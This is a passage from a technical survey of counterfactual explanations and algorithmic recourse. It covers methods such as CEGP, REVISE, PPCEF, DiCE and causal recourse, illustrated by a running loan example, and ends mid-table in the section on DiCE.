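A penalty of this kind can also be low for a counterfactual that does not resemble the class it is meant to belong to. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) illustrates this with house prices. Suppose a model values a house below £500,000, and adding bedrooms without enlarging the house raises the valuation above that. The altered house still resembles houses in general, so the autoencoder can rebuild it well, but it does not resemble houses worth more than £500,000, which tend to be larger.

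Their method, CEGP, therefore pulls the counterfactual towards a *prototype* of the new class. An encoder, the half of an autoencoder that compresses the input, turns each training example into a short list of numbers. The prototype is the average of these lists over the K examples of the new class nearest to x. CEGP adds the squared distance between the encoded counterfactual and this prototype to the loss. Without an encoder, it can use a nearby training example of the new class instead.

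Van Looveren and Klaise generated 1,500 counterfactuals for handwritten digits with each version of the loss. Adding the prototype term to the basic loss cut the average search time from 13.1 to 3.1 seconds. To measure realism, they trained a separate autoencoder on each digit, then divided the new digit's autoencoder's error in rebuilding the counterfactual by the error of the original digit's autoencoder. This ratio was 1.56 with the basic loss, 1.36 with the rebuilding penalty and 1.16 with the prototype term. A ratio above 1 means that the average counterfactual still looked more like the original digit than the new one, even with the prototype term. On medical data about tumour cells, the prototype term reduced the ratio from 2.07 to 0.94. The counterfactuals became less sparse, which makes sense because related measurements, such as the mean and the largest radius of a cell nucleus,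 should change together.

The prototype also helps when the explainer can run the model but has no access to its gradients. Estimating the gradient for a 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit takes two runs per pixel, or 1,568 per step. CEGP can instead drop the prediction loss and move towards the prototype, running the model once per step to check whether the decision has changed.

### Searching inside a generative model

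An explainer can search only among inputs that a generative model can produce, instead of penalising unrealistic ones. *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019) introduced REVISE, which uses a variational autoencoder, a model that learns to generate new records as well as rebuild old ones. The encoder turns x into a point z in a *latent space*, which usually has fewer dimensions than the data. REVISE takes gradient steps from z, decodes each new point into a full record, and stops when the model being explained gives that record the wanted decision.

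In the loan example, the latent space has two dimensions, debt and position on the trend. If debt stays the same, the search can only raise income and time in the job together, so it arrives at increases of $8,200 and 1.64 years. It cannot arrive at a $21,700 raise alone, because the decoder cannot produce a record with that raise and no extra time in the job.

*Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2019) introduces a similar explainer, C-CHVAE. It samples points at growing distances from z, much as growing spheres does around x, so it doesn't need the model's gradient. It also measures similarity in the latent space, so no one has to define a distance between two occupations. Features that cannot change, such as age, stay fixed and affect which other values are likely under the generator, so a 22-year-old gets suggestions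 typical for 22-year-olds.

More realistic counterfactuals can be harder to act on. The C-CHVAE paper measures the difficulty of a suggestion by how many percentiles a person has to move in the population. In its made-up example, raising a monthly income from $2,500 to $10,000 means moving from the 40th to the 95th percentile, a shift of 55. In its experiments with real data, counterfactuals that stayed close to the data tended to be more difficult by this measure.

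A generator can also produce records that are subtly impossible. Joshi and colleagues applied REVISE to a neural network that predicts credit-card defaults. One client's counterfactual had a most recent bill of about 2,060 but a maximum bill over the last six months of about 1,549. The autoencoder had learned that the two amounts are related, but not that the most recent bill can never exceed the maximum. Joshi and colleagues point out this contradiction and suggest searching in the original features instead, where the explainer can impose such rules directly.

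Using a generative model doesn't separate explanations from attacks either. The *natural adversarial example* method searches a generator's latent space for realistic inputs that fool a classifier. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues proved that its objective is the same as C-CHVAE's if both use the same generator and no features are fixed. For the neural network trained on data about defendants, the correlation between the two methods' feature rankings was 1.00 after rounding, compared with 0.65 between C-CHVAE and DeepFool. A method's output seems to depend more on how it searches than on whether its inventors meant it to explain or deceive.

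### Setting a minimum density

Penalties and latent searches favour realistic inputs but set no minimum standard. PPCEF, from Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, sets one by requiring

p(x′ | y′) ≥ δ,

where p(x′ | y′) is the density of x′ among records of the wanted class. The threshold δ is the median density of the training data, so about half of all real records would fail the test themselves.

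To estimate the density, PPCEF uses a *normalizing flow*, a neural network that transforms a simple distribution, usually a bell curve, into the distribution of the data through a series of reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, the flow can trace any record back to a point under the bell curve. It then multiplies the density there by a factor that accounts for stretching. If the steps stretch a region to twice its width, the same probability covers twice the space, so the density halves. PPCEF minimises

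d(x, x′) + λ [ max(0.5 + ε − p(y′ | x′), 0) + max(δ − p(x′ | y′), 0) ],

where p(y′ | x′) is the probability that the classifier gives to the wanted decision. Each term in the brackets becomes zero as soon as x′ meets its requirement, and from then on only the distance and any unmet requirement matter.

With the squared loss, the loan search never quite reached the bank's boundary for any finite λ. If it instead penalises the shortfall in the score itself, as these terms do, it reaches the boundary whenever λ is above about 1.7.

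Wielopolski and colleagues compared PPCEF with five other methods on seven numerical datasets. When the classifier was logistic regression, between 99 and 100 percent of PPCEF's counterfactuals met the density threshold. The table shows the results for HELOC, a 23-feature dataset of applications for home-equity credit.

| Method | Share above the density threshold | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 0% | 0.74 |
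| CEGP | 29% | 0.26 |
| Keane and Smyth (reusing past cases) | 54% | 2.84 |
| PPCEF | 100% | 0.90 |

PPCEF's counterfactuals were more than three times as far from the original records as CEGP's, and they were realistic mainly by the measure that PPCEF optimises. On HELOC, their local outlier factor was in the tens of millions, compared with 1.10 for counterfactuals built from past cases and about 1 for ordinary records. Wielopolski and colleagues note that almost every method got extreme scores on this dataset, so the measure may be unreliable here. Still, a high density under one estimate does not by itself show that a lender would recognise the profile.

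In the newer benchmark by Furman and colleagues, PPCEF and C-CHVAE also combined near-perfect validity with high density. Some of the same researchers developed PPCEF, which uses the same type of flow that the benchmark uses to measure plausibility.

### Plausible, but faithful to what?

When a generator helps choose the counterfactual, the result reflects both the generator and the model. Suppose the bank stops using time in the job and adjusts its cut-off so that our applicant is still 1.3 points short. Searching along the trend with debt unchanged now gives a counterfactual with $21,700 more income and 4.3 more years in the job. It is valid because the bank would approve an applicant with these values, but the extra years don't affect the decision. They appear only because the autoencoder has learned that people with higher incomes have usually been in their jobs longer.

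Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) show the same problem in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, using a network that classifies handwritten digits. They used three explainers to turn a 9 into a 7, and the network classified each result as a 7 with very high confidence. Wachter and colleagues' method produced an image almost identical to the original. A method that seeks confident predictions produced what looked like an adversarial example, and REVISE produced something much more like a real 7. The REVISE image is the most convincing, but it may hide that this network also classifies near-copies of a 9 as 7s, which a developer would want to know.

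Altmeyer and colleagues therefore distinguish two properties. A counterfactual is *plausible* if it could have come from the true distribution of the wanted class, and *faithful* if it could have come from the distribution the model has learned for that class. To generate inputs typical of the learned distribution, they start from random inputs and repeatedly move them towards a higher score for the wanted class, adding a little noise at each step. They measure the unfaithfulness of a counterfactual x′ by its average distance to these generated inputs, and its implausibility by its average distance to real records of the class.

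Their explainer, ECCCo, needs no separate generator. Its loss adds two terms to the usual prediction and distance terms. The first is the *energy*, which is low when the model gives the wanted class a high raw score. The second uses *conformal prediction*, which returns the set of classes that remain credible at a chosen error rate, judged on held-out data. A large set means that the model is uncertain, so ECCCo penalises it. The counterfactual is then only as plausible as the model allows. Altmeyer and colleagues report that, for models whose gradients are available, ECCCo performs as well as the best methods with generators.

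This approach can go wrong with the linear loan model, whose score keeps rising with income. The model's "typical" approved applicants therefore have the highest incomes the search permits, and a counterfactual drawn towards them would be useless as advice, even though it would be faithful to the model.

A developer looking for faults should prioritize counterfactuals that are faithful to the model, while an applicant needs a plausible change. Computing both kinds is useful because a large gap between them suggests that the model has learned something unlike the data. Whether people learn more from plausible counterfactuals is a separate question that needs empirical testing.

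### Images

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Changing each by one brightness step out of 255 is invisible. But if the classifier's score adds the numbers up with weights of similar size, these small changes can together shift the score as much as switching 590 of the numbers from darkest to brightest. A search for the smallest change will find such combinations. Requiring sparsity does not help much, since it only replaces the faint pattern with a few bright specks.

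Freiesleben adds that photographs of different classes are usually far apart, and that the training images fill only a tiny part of the space between them. The nearest input with a different class is therefore likely to lie where the classifier had no training data. A small table has fewer such gaps, and its features depend on one another in simpler ways.

Searching in an autoencoder's latent space works for small images such as digits, but tends to blur photographs. Newer explainers use *diffusion models*, which learn to remove noise from images and can generate a picture by starting from noise and cleaning it up step by step. DiME, a method that Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie published in 2022, adapts this process:

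1. Add a moderate amount of noise to the photograph, enough to hide the details but not the overall layout.
2. Remove a little of the noise with the diffusion model.
3. Shift the image slightly towards the wanted class, using the classifier's gradient, and back towards the original photograph, using a distance penalty.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no noise remains, then check the classifier's decision.

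The classifier alone would push the image towards an invisible pattern, but the next denoising step removes most patterns that do not belong in a photograph and leaves changes such as a wider smile. Adding more noise at the start allows larger changes but preserves less of the original.

Ordinary classifiers are not trained on noisy images, so their gradients on them are unreliable. DiME therefore first produces a clean version of the current image and computes the gradient on that, which makes the method slow. The objection about faithfulness also applies to diffusion models. If a classifier predicts age only from wrinkles, the diffusion model may add grey hair as well, because the two usually appear together in photographs.

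### Text, graphs and time series

Words cannot be changed by small amounts, and deleting the ones that most affect the model's prediction often leaves an unnatural sentence. Explainers for text therefore use a language model to write the altered version.

MiCE, which Ross, Marasović and Peters introduced in 2021, first trains a language model to fill in blanks in a text to match a given label. To explain a decision, it blanks out the words that most influence the classifier, as measured by the gradient, and uses the language model to fill the blanks to match the desired label. It varies the share of words it removes and keeps the smallest edit that changes the decision. For the review "The plot is slow, but I loved every minute", it might replace "loved" with "hated".

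Polyjuice, published the same year by Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, generates variations of a sentence without using the classifier. Its language model learned from pairs of similar sentences, and the user can ask for a particular type of change, such as a negation or a different quantity. The user then runs the classifier on the variations and keeps those that change its decision. The sentences are usually fluent, and the same set can test several classifiers, but the nearest counterfactual may not be among them.

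Freiesleben's distinction is easier to apply to text than to loans. Changing "loved" to "hated" reverses the meaning of a review, so the classifier should change its decision. If replacing "plot" with "story" also changes the decision, the classifier has made a mistake.

In a graph, such as a molecule or a social network, a minimal change usually means adding or removing as few nodes or connections as possible. The result must also obey the rules of the domain. For example, a carbon atom cannot have five ordinary bonds. In a time series, such as a heartbeat recording, changing every measurement slightly produces the same invisible noise as it does in images. Some explainers instead replace one continuous stretch with the matching stretch from a similar recording of the other class, keeping the stretch as short as possible. A doctor can check an explanation such as "the reading would have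 been normal if this half-second had looked like that".

### Language models' counterfactuals about themselves

Users can also ask a language model directly what would have changed its decision. This needs no search and produces a fluent answer, but the answer is the model's prediction of its own behaviour and may be wrong.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested this with data that can be written as a table or as ordinary text. The researchers gave a model a description of a case, such as a patient, and asked for a prediction. They then asked the model to alter the case so that its prediction would change, for example by lowering the patient's blood pressure to 110. Running the model on the altered case shows whether the counterfactual is valid, and the table version lets the researchers measure the size of the change.

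When asked simply for a counterfactual, the leading models of 2025 almost always gave a valid one, but their changes were much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest change that would work, they tended to make changes too small to alter their own predictions. In the loan example, this would be like first telling the applicant to earn $120,000, which is valid but gives little idea of where the boundary lies, and then, when asked for the minimum, saying $45,000, which is too low to change the decision.

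Those models are no longer the strongest, so the results may not describe current ones. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines how a model's size and the wording of the request affect these explanations. It measures validity, closeness to the original text, and whether the edits change the words that people had marked as the reasons for the correct label. This last measure can give a faithful counterfactual a low score, because when the model's prediction depends on words that people consider irrelevant, the counterfactual should change those words instead.

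A model's own counterfactual can still be a useful place to start a search. Suppose a language model applied the bank's rule and suggested an income of $120,000 to our applicant. A binary search between that figure and the applicant's actual income of $40,000 would take six further runs to show that the boundary lies between $61,250 and $62,500. If the model's decisions vary from run to run, each test needs repeating, especially near the boundary.

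## Restricting the counterfactual to changes a person can make

A plausible counterfactual can still be useless as advice, like the one that makes an applicant ten years younger. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore search over actions instead of altered inputs. An action a lists a change for every feature (possibly zero), and the *action set* A(x) contains the actions open to a person with features x. The task is to

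minimise cost(a; x) subject to b(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x).

Some features are immutable, so the only change allowed is zero. Others are conditionally immutable. For example, a person can gain a doctorate but cannot lose one. The remaining features can change only within set limits, in allowed directions and by fixed steps, which rules out changes such as going from five credit cards to half a card.

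Ustun and colleagues solve this as an integer program. They list the permitted changes for each feature and work out the cost of each in advance. For our applicant, who is 1.3 points short, the program is

minimise Σ cⱼₖ vⱼₖ subject to Σ wⱼ aⱼₖ vⱼₖ ≥ 1.3,

where aⱼₖ is the k-th permitted change to feature j, cⱼₖ is its cost and wⱼ is the feature's weight in the score. The variable vⱼₖ is 1 if the solver picks that change and 0 if not, and the solver may pick at most one change per feature. In their experiments it took less than a tenth of a second to return the cheapest action or prove that none exists.

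Suppose our applicant needs the loan within a year. They can stay in the job for 6 or 12 more months, earn up to $3,000 more in steps of $1,000, and repay $2,000 or $4,000 of debt. With "no change" as an option for each feature, there are 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 combinations. Making the largest change to each feature adds 0.5 + 0.18 + 0.4 = 1.08 points, which raises the score only to −0.22, so this applicant has no recourse.

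Whether a person has recourse depends on the limits. If income could rise indefinitely, everyone would have recourse under the bank's score. Ustun and colleagues advise setting loose limits, because the need for a drastic change will then show up as a high cost. They measure cost in percentiles of the population. A cost of 0.25 means the person has to move at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more.

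Ustun and colleagues audited nine logistic regressions trained on 30,000 credit-card records, assuming that people could change only their payments, spending and education. The models differed in the strength of a penalty that pushes weights to zero. Test error barely changed as the penalty grew. With weak penalties, everyone the model refused had recourse. Stronger penalties removed features that people could change, which left some people with no recourse. For the others, the median difficulty of the required changes, measured by a cost function, rose from 0.20 to 0.39. The researchers traced the lack of recourse to a feature recording whether someone had *ever* defaulted. Replacing it with one for recent defaults would let people recover by waiting.

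Training data also affects the cost. On another credit dataset, leaving people under 35 out of the training data raised the median cost for young adults from 0.14 to 0.66, although the models trained with and without them approved the same share of people.

### Proving that no change is enough

An optimiser's failure to find a counterfactual does not prove that none exists. In *Prediction without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) treat proving this as a separate task, which they call *recourse verification*. Their smallest example has two yes/no features, whether a person has applied before and whether they are at least 60. Both can change from no to yes, but not back. Of the 42 people with a yes for both, 27 did not repay their loans, so the most accurate model refuses the whole group. Since neither feature can change back, none of the 42 can do anything to reverse the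 refusal, including the 15 who did repay.

The method builds a *reachable set*, R(x) = {x + a : a ∈ A(x)}, of inputs the person can reach from x by taking an action in A(x), and runs the model on each one. If the model approves any of them, the person has recourse. If it rejects them all, the person has no recourse when the set is complete, but may still have recourse through a missing input when it is incomplete. A solver builds the set by finding the smallest possible action, ruling it out, and repeating until no action remains. The set depends on the person's options and not on the model, so a bank can reuse it for every model it considers.

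The table gives the share of refused people who had no recourse on three lending datasets.

| Data | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

On HELOC, the boosted trees and the random forest were about equally accurate, so a lender could leave fewer people without recourse by choosing the boosted trees. Kothari and colleagues used only indisputable constraints, such as that a person gets older as their account history grows. Real applicants face further limits, so the true shares without recourse are probably higher.

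Simpler constraints hid the problem: when the researchers required only that features change in whole-number steps and fixed directions, about 99 percent of the people refused by the HELOC logistic regression seemed to have recourse. On the boosted trees, they also tested DiCE, Mothilal and colleagues' method. It gave 42.1 percent of refused people advice that broke a constraint and gave no advice to another 42.7 percent, although about half of that second group had recourse.

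Checking that known applicants have recourse does not guarantee that future applicants will. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks whole regions of possible applicants. Its method for linear models, ReVer, looks for the largest *box*, defined by a range of values for each feature, in which nobody has recourse.

The loan example shows how such a proof works. Multiplying each one-year limit above by its feature's weight in the score and adding the results gives a maximum gain of 1.08 points. Everyone with an income of at most $40,000, at most one year in the job and at least $12,000 of debt needs to gain at least 1.3 points. A gain cannot be both at most 1.08 and at least 1.3, so nobody in this box has recourse. Farkas' lemma (1902) guarantees that any set of linear inequalities without a solution yields a contradiction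 of this kind, so ReVer searches for the box and the contradiction together.

Lawless and colleagues compared ReVer with the usual audit, which tests only the training records that fall in a region. They used 155 HELOC regions, each containing people with the same immutable features. In 37.4 percent of the regions, the usual audit found recourse for every record it tested, although some possible applicant in the region had none. ReVer took under five seconds on average.

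ReVer also needs no data about individuals. Lawless and colleagues applied it to a published scoring system for criminal sentencing in Pennsylvania, which rates offenders as low-risk if they score under five points. Even when they let everything except age and gender change, including criminal history, they found two groups, defined by age and gender, that could never be rated low-risk. The method does not yet extend to tree ensembles because the optimisation problem would be too large.

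### What the advice takes for granted

All these methods need someone to specify which changes people can make and how hard each one is. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that the resulting advice rests on four assumptions that designers easily overlook; none of the four holds in the loan example.

*The same change in a feature can come from different actions, which may also change other features.* "Earn $21,700 more" could mean changing employers, working longer hours or waiting for a raise. Changing employers resets the time in the job, so the raise would have to be $30,000. If the raise comes from the present employer in 18 months, the extra time contributes 0.75 points and a raise of about $9,200 is enough. Advice that mentions only income can mislead an applicant into changing jobs without knowing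 that the bank counts time in the job. Ustun and colleagues suggest adding a list of the features that must not change.

MAD weighting uses the data to compare different changes, so the comparison depends on who else applies. Two banks could therefore give our applicant different advice, one to wait 2.6 years and the other to earn $21,700 more. Percentile costs have this weakness too, although an expert can adjust them. Some researchers have measured personal costs in user studies.

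Choosing a counterfactual by distance alone ignores how the change would affect the rest of the person's life. Waiting 2.6 years may be the smallest change by distance, but it may mean turning down a job with better health insurance. A raise is worth having even if the bank refuses again.

*The model is stable, monotonic and limited to two outcomes.* The bank's score is monotonic, so going further than the advice never lowers it. Another model might favour people with two to four years in the job over those with five, and an applicant who waited too long would miss the target. Real lenders also set interest rates, so they have more than two possible outcomes. If our bank offered its lower rate from a score of 1, qualifying for it would take 4.6 more years instead of 2.6. The model also stops being stable whenever the bank retrains it.

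More information about the applicant would help the bank judge how hard each change would be for them and whether it would conflict with their other goals. But Barocas and colleagues point out that the bank would then have to know about the applicant's health, family and plans. Respecting the applicant's choices would mean invading their privacy. Asking applicants which changes they are willing to consider is less intrusive, though they may not be able to list every constraint in advance.

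### When one change causes another

Barocas and colleagues describe the links between features in words, while Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, put them into the optimisation problem. In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 is $25,000 short. The counterfactuals are a $25,000 raise or $5,000 more in the bank. But if people in this position save 30 percent of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance, which counts as $15,000 and makes up the rest of the shortfall.

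Wachter and colleagues had already suggested calculating a change in income together with a change of career, to keep the counterfactual realistic. Doing this systematically requires a *structural causal model*. It consists of observed variables, background variables that stand for everything outside the model, and an equation for how each observed variable arises from its causes. For the loan, suppose each year in the job raises income by $2,000. With money in thousands, the equations are

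years := U₁, income := 2 · years + U₂, debt := U₃.

U₂ covers everything else that affects pay, such as qualifications. An *intervention*, written do(years := a), replaces the equation for years with the value a and leaves the other equations alone. Finding out what it would do for one person takes three steps:

1. Infer the background variables from the person's data. Our applicant earns $40,000 after one year, so U₂ = 38.
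2. Replace the equation for the variable that the person acts on, here with years := 3.1.
3. Work out the other variables. Income becomes 2 · 3.1 + 38 = 44.2.

The score is then 2.652 + 1.55 − 1.2 − 3 = 0.002, and the bank approves. Each extra year adds 0.5 points directly and 0.12 through income, so the applicant needs 1.3 / 0.62 ≈ 2.1 more years instead of 2.6. The ordinary search misses this because it counts every difference between x and x′, and the new profile is 1.47 MADs from the old one, compared with 1.3 for the ordinary counterfactual. But the applicant only has to act on the 2.1 years, which account for 1.05 MADs, and income rises as a result.

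The ordinary advice would still work here, but half a year late. In other cases it fails, as when a farmer is told to move a rice paddy uphill for a better yield, but the lower temperature there may cancel the benefit. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, acting on an ordinary counterfactual is guaranteed to reverse the decision only if the changed features don't affect any others.

For 50 people in the German credit data, actions taken from ordinary counterfactuals required more effort than actions chosen with a causal model, by an average of 39 percent for a logistic regression and 65 percent for a decision tree. The researchers estimated the causal equations by linear regression and used them to calculate the effort, so these percentages are only as reliable as the equations.

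The causal view also changes what counts as actionable. A person cannot directly change their credit score, but it changes when their savings do, so an explainer shouldn't hold it fixed. The do-operator cuts a variable off from its causes, but some actions don't. Someone who borrows from relatives to increase a bank balance, for example, can also keep saving. Karimi and colleagues represent such actions with *additive* interventions, which add an amount to a variable and leave its equation in place. If our applicant waits one year, the additive advice is to find $11,340 more income on top of the usual $2,000, which arrives anyway. A change of employer is harder to represent because it alters both income and time in the job. Karimi and colleagues leave such actions to later work.

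### Getting accepted or becoming qualified

Causal recourse still aims only to change the model's decision. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, give the example of a hospital that admits visitors if a model predicts that they don't have Covid. Because the model uses symptoms, the easiest recourse may be to take cough drops, which change the prediction but don't cure the infection. They call a changed decision *acceptance* and a change in the real condition *improvement*, and argue that recourse should aim for improvement.

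König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) write the three problems in one notation in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*. In the table, c is the cost and t is the required probability of success. Xᵖ is the person's profile after the action, and Lᵖ = 1 means that they are then qualified, which here means that they would repay.

| Problem | Minimise | Subject to |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | c(x, x′) | b(x′) = approve |
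| Causal recourse | c(x, a) | P(b(Xᵖ) = approve ∣ x, do(a)) ≥ t |
| Improvement-focused recourse | c(x, a) | P(Lᵖ = 1 ∣ x, do(a)) ≥ t |

Suppose people repay exactly when their income exceeds their debt by at least $33,000. Our applicant's margin is $28,000. The counterfactual explanation is 2.6 more years in the job, and causal recourse shortens this to 2.1. But after 2.1 years the margin is only $32,200, so the bank would approve a loan that the applicant could not repay. The smallest improvement that would make the applicant able to repay is a $5,000 raise, a change of 0.5 MADs. With that raise, though, their score is −1.0 and the bank refuses the loan.

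König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup argue against requiring recourse to bring both acceptance and improvement, since that would withhold an easy way of becoming qualified merely because the model would still reject the person. They would instead change the decision system so that it uses the causal model and the person's earlier data to predict whether someone who has followed the advice is now qualified. They also think that aiming for improvement is better for both the bank and the applicant. A bank that promises to honour advice which doesn't improve repayment commits itself to bad loans. If it makes no promise, the applicant may follow the advice and still be rejected by a new model. The 2025 paper adds that when people act on recourse through features that do not cause the outcome, their actions can make that recourse stop working once the bank retrains its model.

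The case for improvement applies only to explanations given as advice. An applicant who wants to contest the refusal needs to know what the model used, even if it was as superficial as a cough. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup accept this, and add that gaming a model may be justified if its task is morally questionable.

In their experiments, improvement-focused recourse led to improvement and acceptance. But the data were at least partly simulated, and the method was given correct causal knowledge. A real bank would have to know what causes repayment, and as Kothari and colleagues note, lenders observe repayment only for the people they approve.

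### When nobody knows the causal model

The main objection to causal recourse is that anyone is unlikely to have the equations it requires. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that, unless the action affects no other features, recourse can in general be guaranteed only with the true equations. They also prove that no amount or type of data can establish what these equations are.

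Suppose half of the employees who take a training course get promoted, and so do half of those who don't. The course may make no difference to anyone, or it may reverse everyone's result, helping half the staff and harming the rest. A randomised trial would give the same figures either way, because nobody can both take the course and not take it. If an employee skipped the course and missed the promotion, advising them to take it would make sense only in the second case.

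Karimi and colleagues offer two ways of managing without a guarantee. The *probabilistic* version considers many possible equations, weighted by how well they fit the data, and assumes that background influences are normally distributed and simply add to the rest. It then looks for the cheapest action whose expected approval probability, minus a safety margin for uncertainty, is at least one half:

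E[h] − γ · SD[h] ≥ 0.5,

where h is the model's probability of approval after the action and γ sets the margin.

If the annual raise in the loan example is uncertain, with a mean of $2,000 and a standard deviation of $500, waiting 2.1 years has only about an even chance of success. Allowing for a raise of only $1,000, two standard deviations below the mean, increases the wait to just over 2.3 years and the chance of success to about 98 percent. The ordinary counterfactual, a wait of 2.6 years, works even with no raise, so it is the cautious choice when side effects can only help.

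The *subpopulation* version makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates an action's average effect among people who share the features that the action leaves unchanged, so its advice is less personal. Waiting changes our applicant's time in the job and income, so debt is the only feature left to match on. The estimate would use the typical income of people with the same debt and 3.1 years in the job, even though our applicant may earn much less. Matching on qualifications or occupation as well would narrow the group.

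The researchers tested both versions on a partly simulated loan model with seven variables, whose true equations they knew. The figures are for a lender that uses logistic regression.

| How the method handles the equations | Advice that worked | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| Fits one set of linear equations | 19% | 15.4 |
| Fits one set of flexible equations | 41% | 15.6 |
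| Probabilistic | 100% | 18.0 |
| Subpopulation (neural network) | 94% | 23.7 |

Relying on one fitted set of equations worked very badly here, though when the lender's model was a random forest, even the linear equations gave advice that worked 94 percent of the time. Following the probabilistic version's advice took only about 14 percent more effort than following advice based on perfect knowledge. This approach handles uncertainty about the equations well, but both versions still assume that someone knows which features affect which, and that no hidden factor influences several of them. An expert can perhaps draw such a graph for seven features, but the objection still applies to the hundreds that a lender might use.

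*FCx* tries to learn the causal graph from the data. It defines a counterfactual as feasible if it gets the desired decision, satisfies expert-supplied constraints, and keeps every value within its permitted range. The hard constraints are logical rules, such as that age must rise if education does. The soft constraints come from the PC algorithm, which infers a causal graph by testing which features remain related when others are held fixed.

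A counterfactual that is feasible in this sense obeys some sensible rules, but no one has checked that an action leads to it. The rule on education, for example, accepts a doctorate that takes one year. FCx also enforces its hard constraints through penalties in the loss, which discourage violations but cannot by themselves rule them out. The soft constraints apply to features with no arrow between them, and push their covariance, a measure of whether they vary together, towards zero. But if time in the job raises income and income raises savings, time in the job and savings will vary together without a direct arrow. Covariance also has no direction, so an applicant cannot learn from it whether raising one feature will raise the other.

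### Backtracking counterfactuals

"If the applicant had earned $45,000" can be read as an intervention or as a backtracking counterfactual. Following Lewis, most philosophers use the first reading and imagine a small miracle that changes the income but not the past. The do-operator makes this precise. In *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) formalise the second reading, in which every causal law still holds and the background conditions would have had to differ. They cite psychological experiments in which people switch between the two readings depending on context.

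The readings can give different loan decisions. If an intervention sets income to $45,000, the applicant still has one year in the job, scores −1.0 and is refused. Under backtracking, income must still equal 2 · years + U₂, which allows several answers.

| What differed in the background | Years in job | U₂ | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only other influences on pay | 1 | 43 | −1.0 | refuse |
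| Only time in the job | 3.5 | 38 | 0.25 | approve |
| Some of each | 2.25 | 40.5 | −0.375 | refuse |

Von Kügelgen and colleagues choose among these using a probability distribution over alternative backgrounds that favours those close to the actual one. They regard backtracking as a complement to interventions that is suited to diagnosis. A loan officer can use it to learn what kind of history would normally explain a $45,000 income, but an applicant deciding what to do next needs to know the effect of an action.

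Letting every background condition vary can make the diagnosis too loose, since it might attribute a higher income partly to a different place of birth or alter conditions that have nothing to do with income. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (de Aguas and Jullum, 2026) lets the user choose a *scope*, the set of background conditions that may differ, and holds the rest at their actual values. If only time in the job may differ, the table's second row is the only answer. If only U₂ may differ, the result is the same as for an intervention. If only debt may differ, there is no answer, because debt has no effect on income in this model.

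The scope determines what may differ, but the user still has to decide which differences are more plausible. Data on actual applicants cannot settle this in general, because the answer depends on how one person's circumstances relate to circumstances they never had. De Aguas and Jullum recommend trying several assumptions to see how much the explanation changes. They also give conditions under which an intervention on observed features can reproduce the backtracking explanation. Even when those conditions hold, the explanation becomes advice only if the person can carry out the intervention and it has the expected effect.

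## Giving several counterfactuals, or one for a whole group

A bank rarely knows which changes an applicant can make. Our applicant may be able to wait 2.6 years but not raise their income by $21,700, or the reverse, so an explainer that returns only the nearest counterfactual may return one that the applicant can't act on. Wachter and colleagues suggested in 2017 that several varied counterfactuals may help more than the closest one.

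Even when the criteria are settled, the counterfactuals depend on how an explainer combines them. Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, combined two criteria, closeness to x and density of the surrounding data. They tried a weighted sum, closeness with a minimum density, and density with a limit on distance. The resulting counterfactuals were widely scattered on both of their datasets. Designers seldom justify how they combine criteria, and a compromise may satisfy none of the criteria well.

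### How DiCE finds a set

DiCE, the method of Mothilal and colleagues, searches for k counterfactuals c₁, …, c_k at the same time. It minimises

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y′) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K).

The first term penalises counterfactuals that miss the wanted decision. It falls to zero once the model's probability of approval reaches about 73 percent, so raising the probability further has no benefit. The middle term penalises distance from x, and the last rewards differences among the counterfactuals. After trying various weights, Mothilal and colleagues settled on λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1.

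K is a table of similarities between the counterfactuals, with entries

K_ij = 1 / (1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ)),

and det(K) is its determinant. With two counterfactuals at a distance d from each other, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)². It is 0 for identical counterfactuals, 0.17 at a distance of 0.1, and close to 1 when they are far apart. Our applicant's two simplest routes, 2.6 more years in the job and $21,700 more income, are 3.47 apart, which gives 0.95.

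That figure uses the sum of the MAD-scaled changes, as in earlier sections. DiCE divides the sum by the number of features, which reduces the distance to 1.16 and the determinant to 0.79. The table applies DiCE's version to three pairs and leaves out the term for the decision.

| Pair of counterfactuals | det(K) | Average distance from x | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 more years; 2.7 more years | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
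| 2.6 more years; $21,700 more income | 0.79 | 0.58 | −0.50 |
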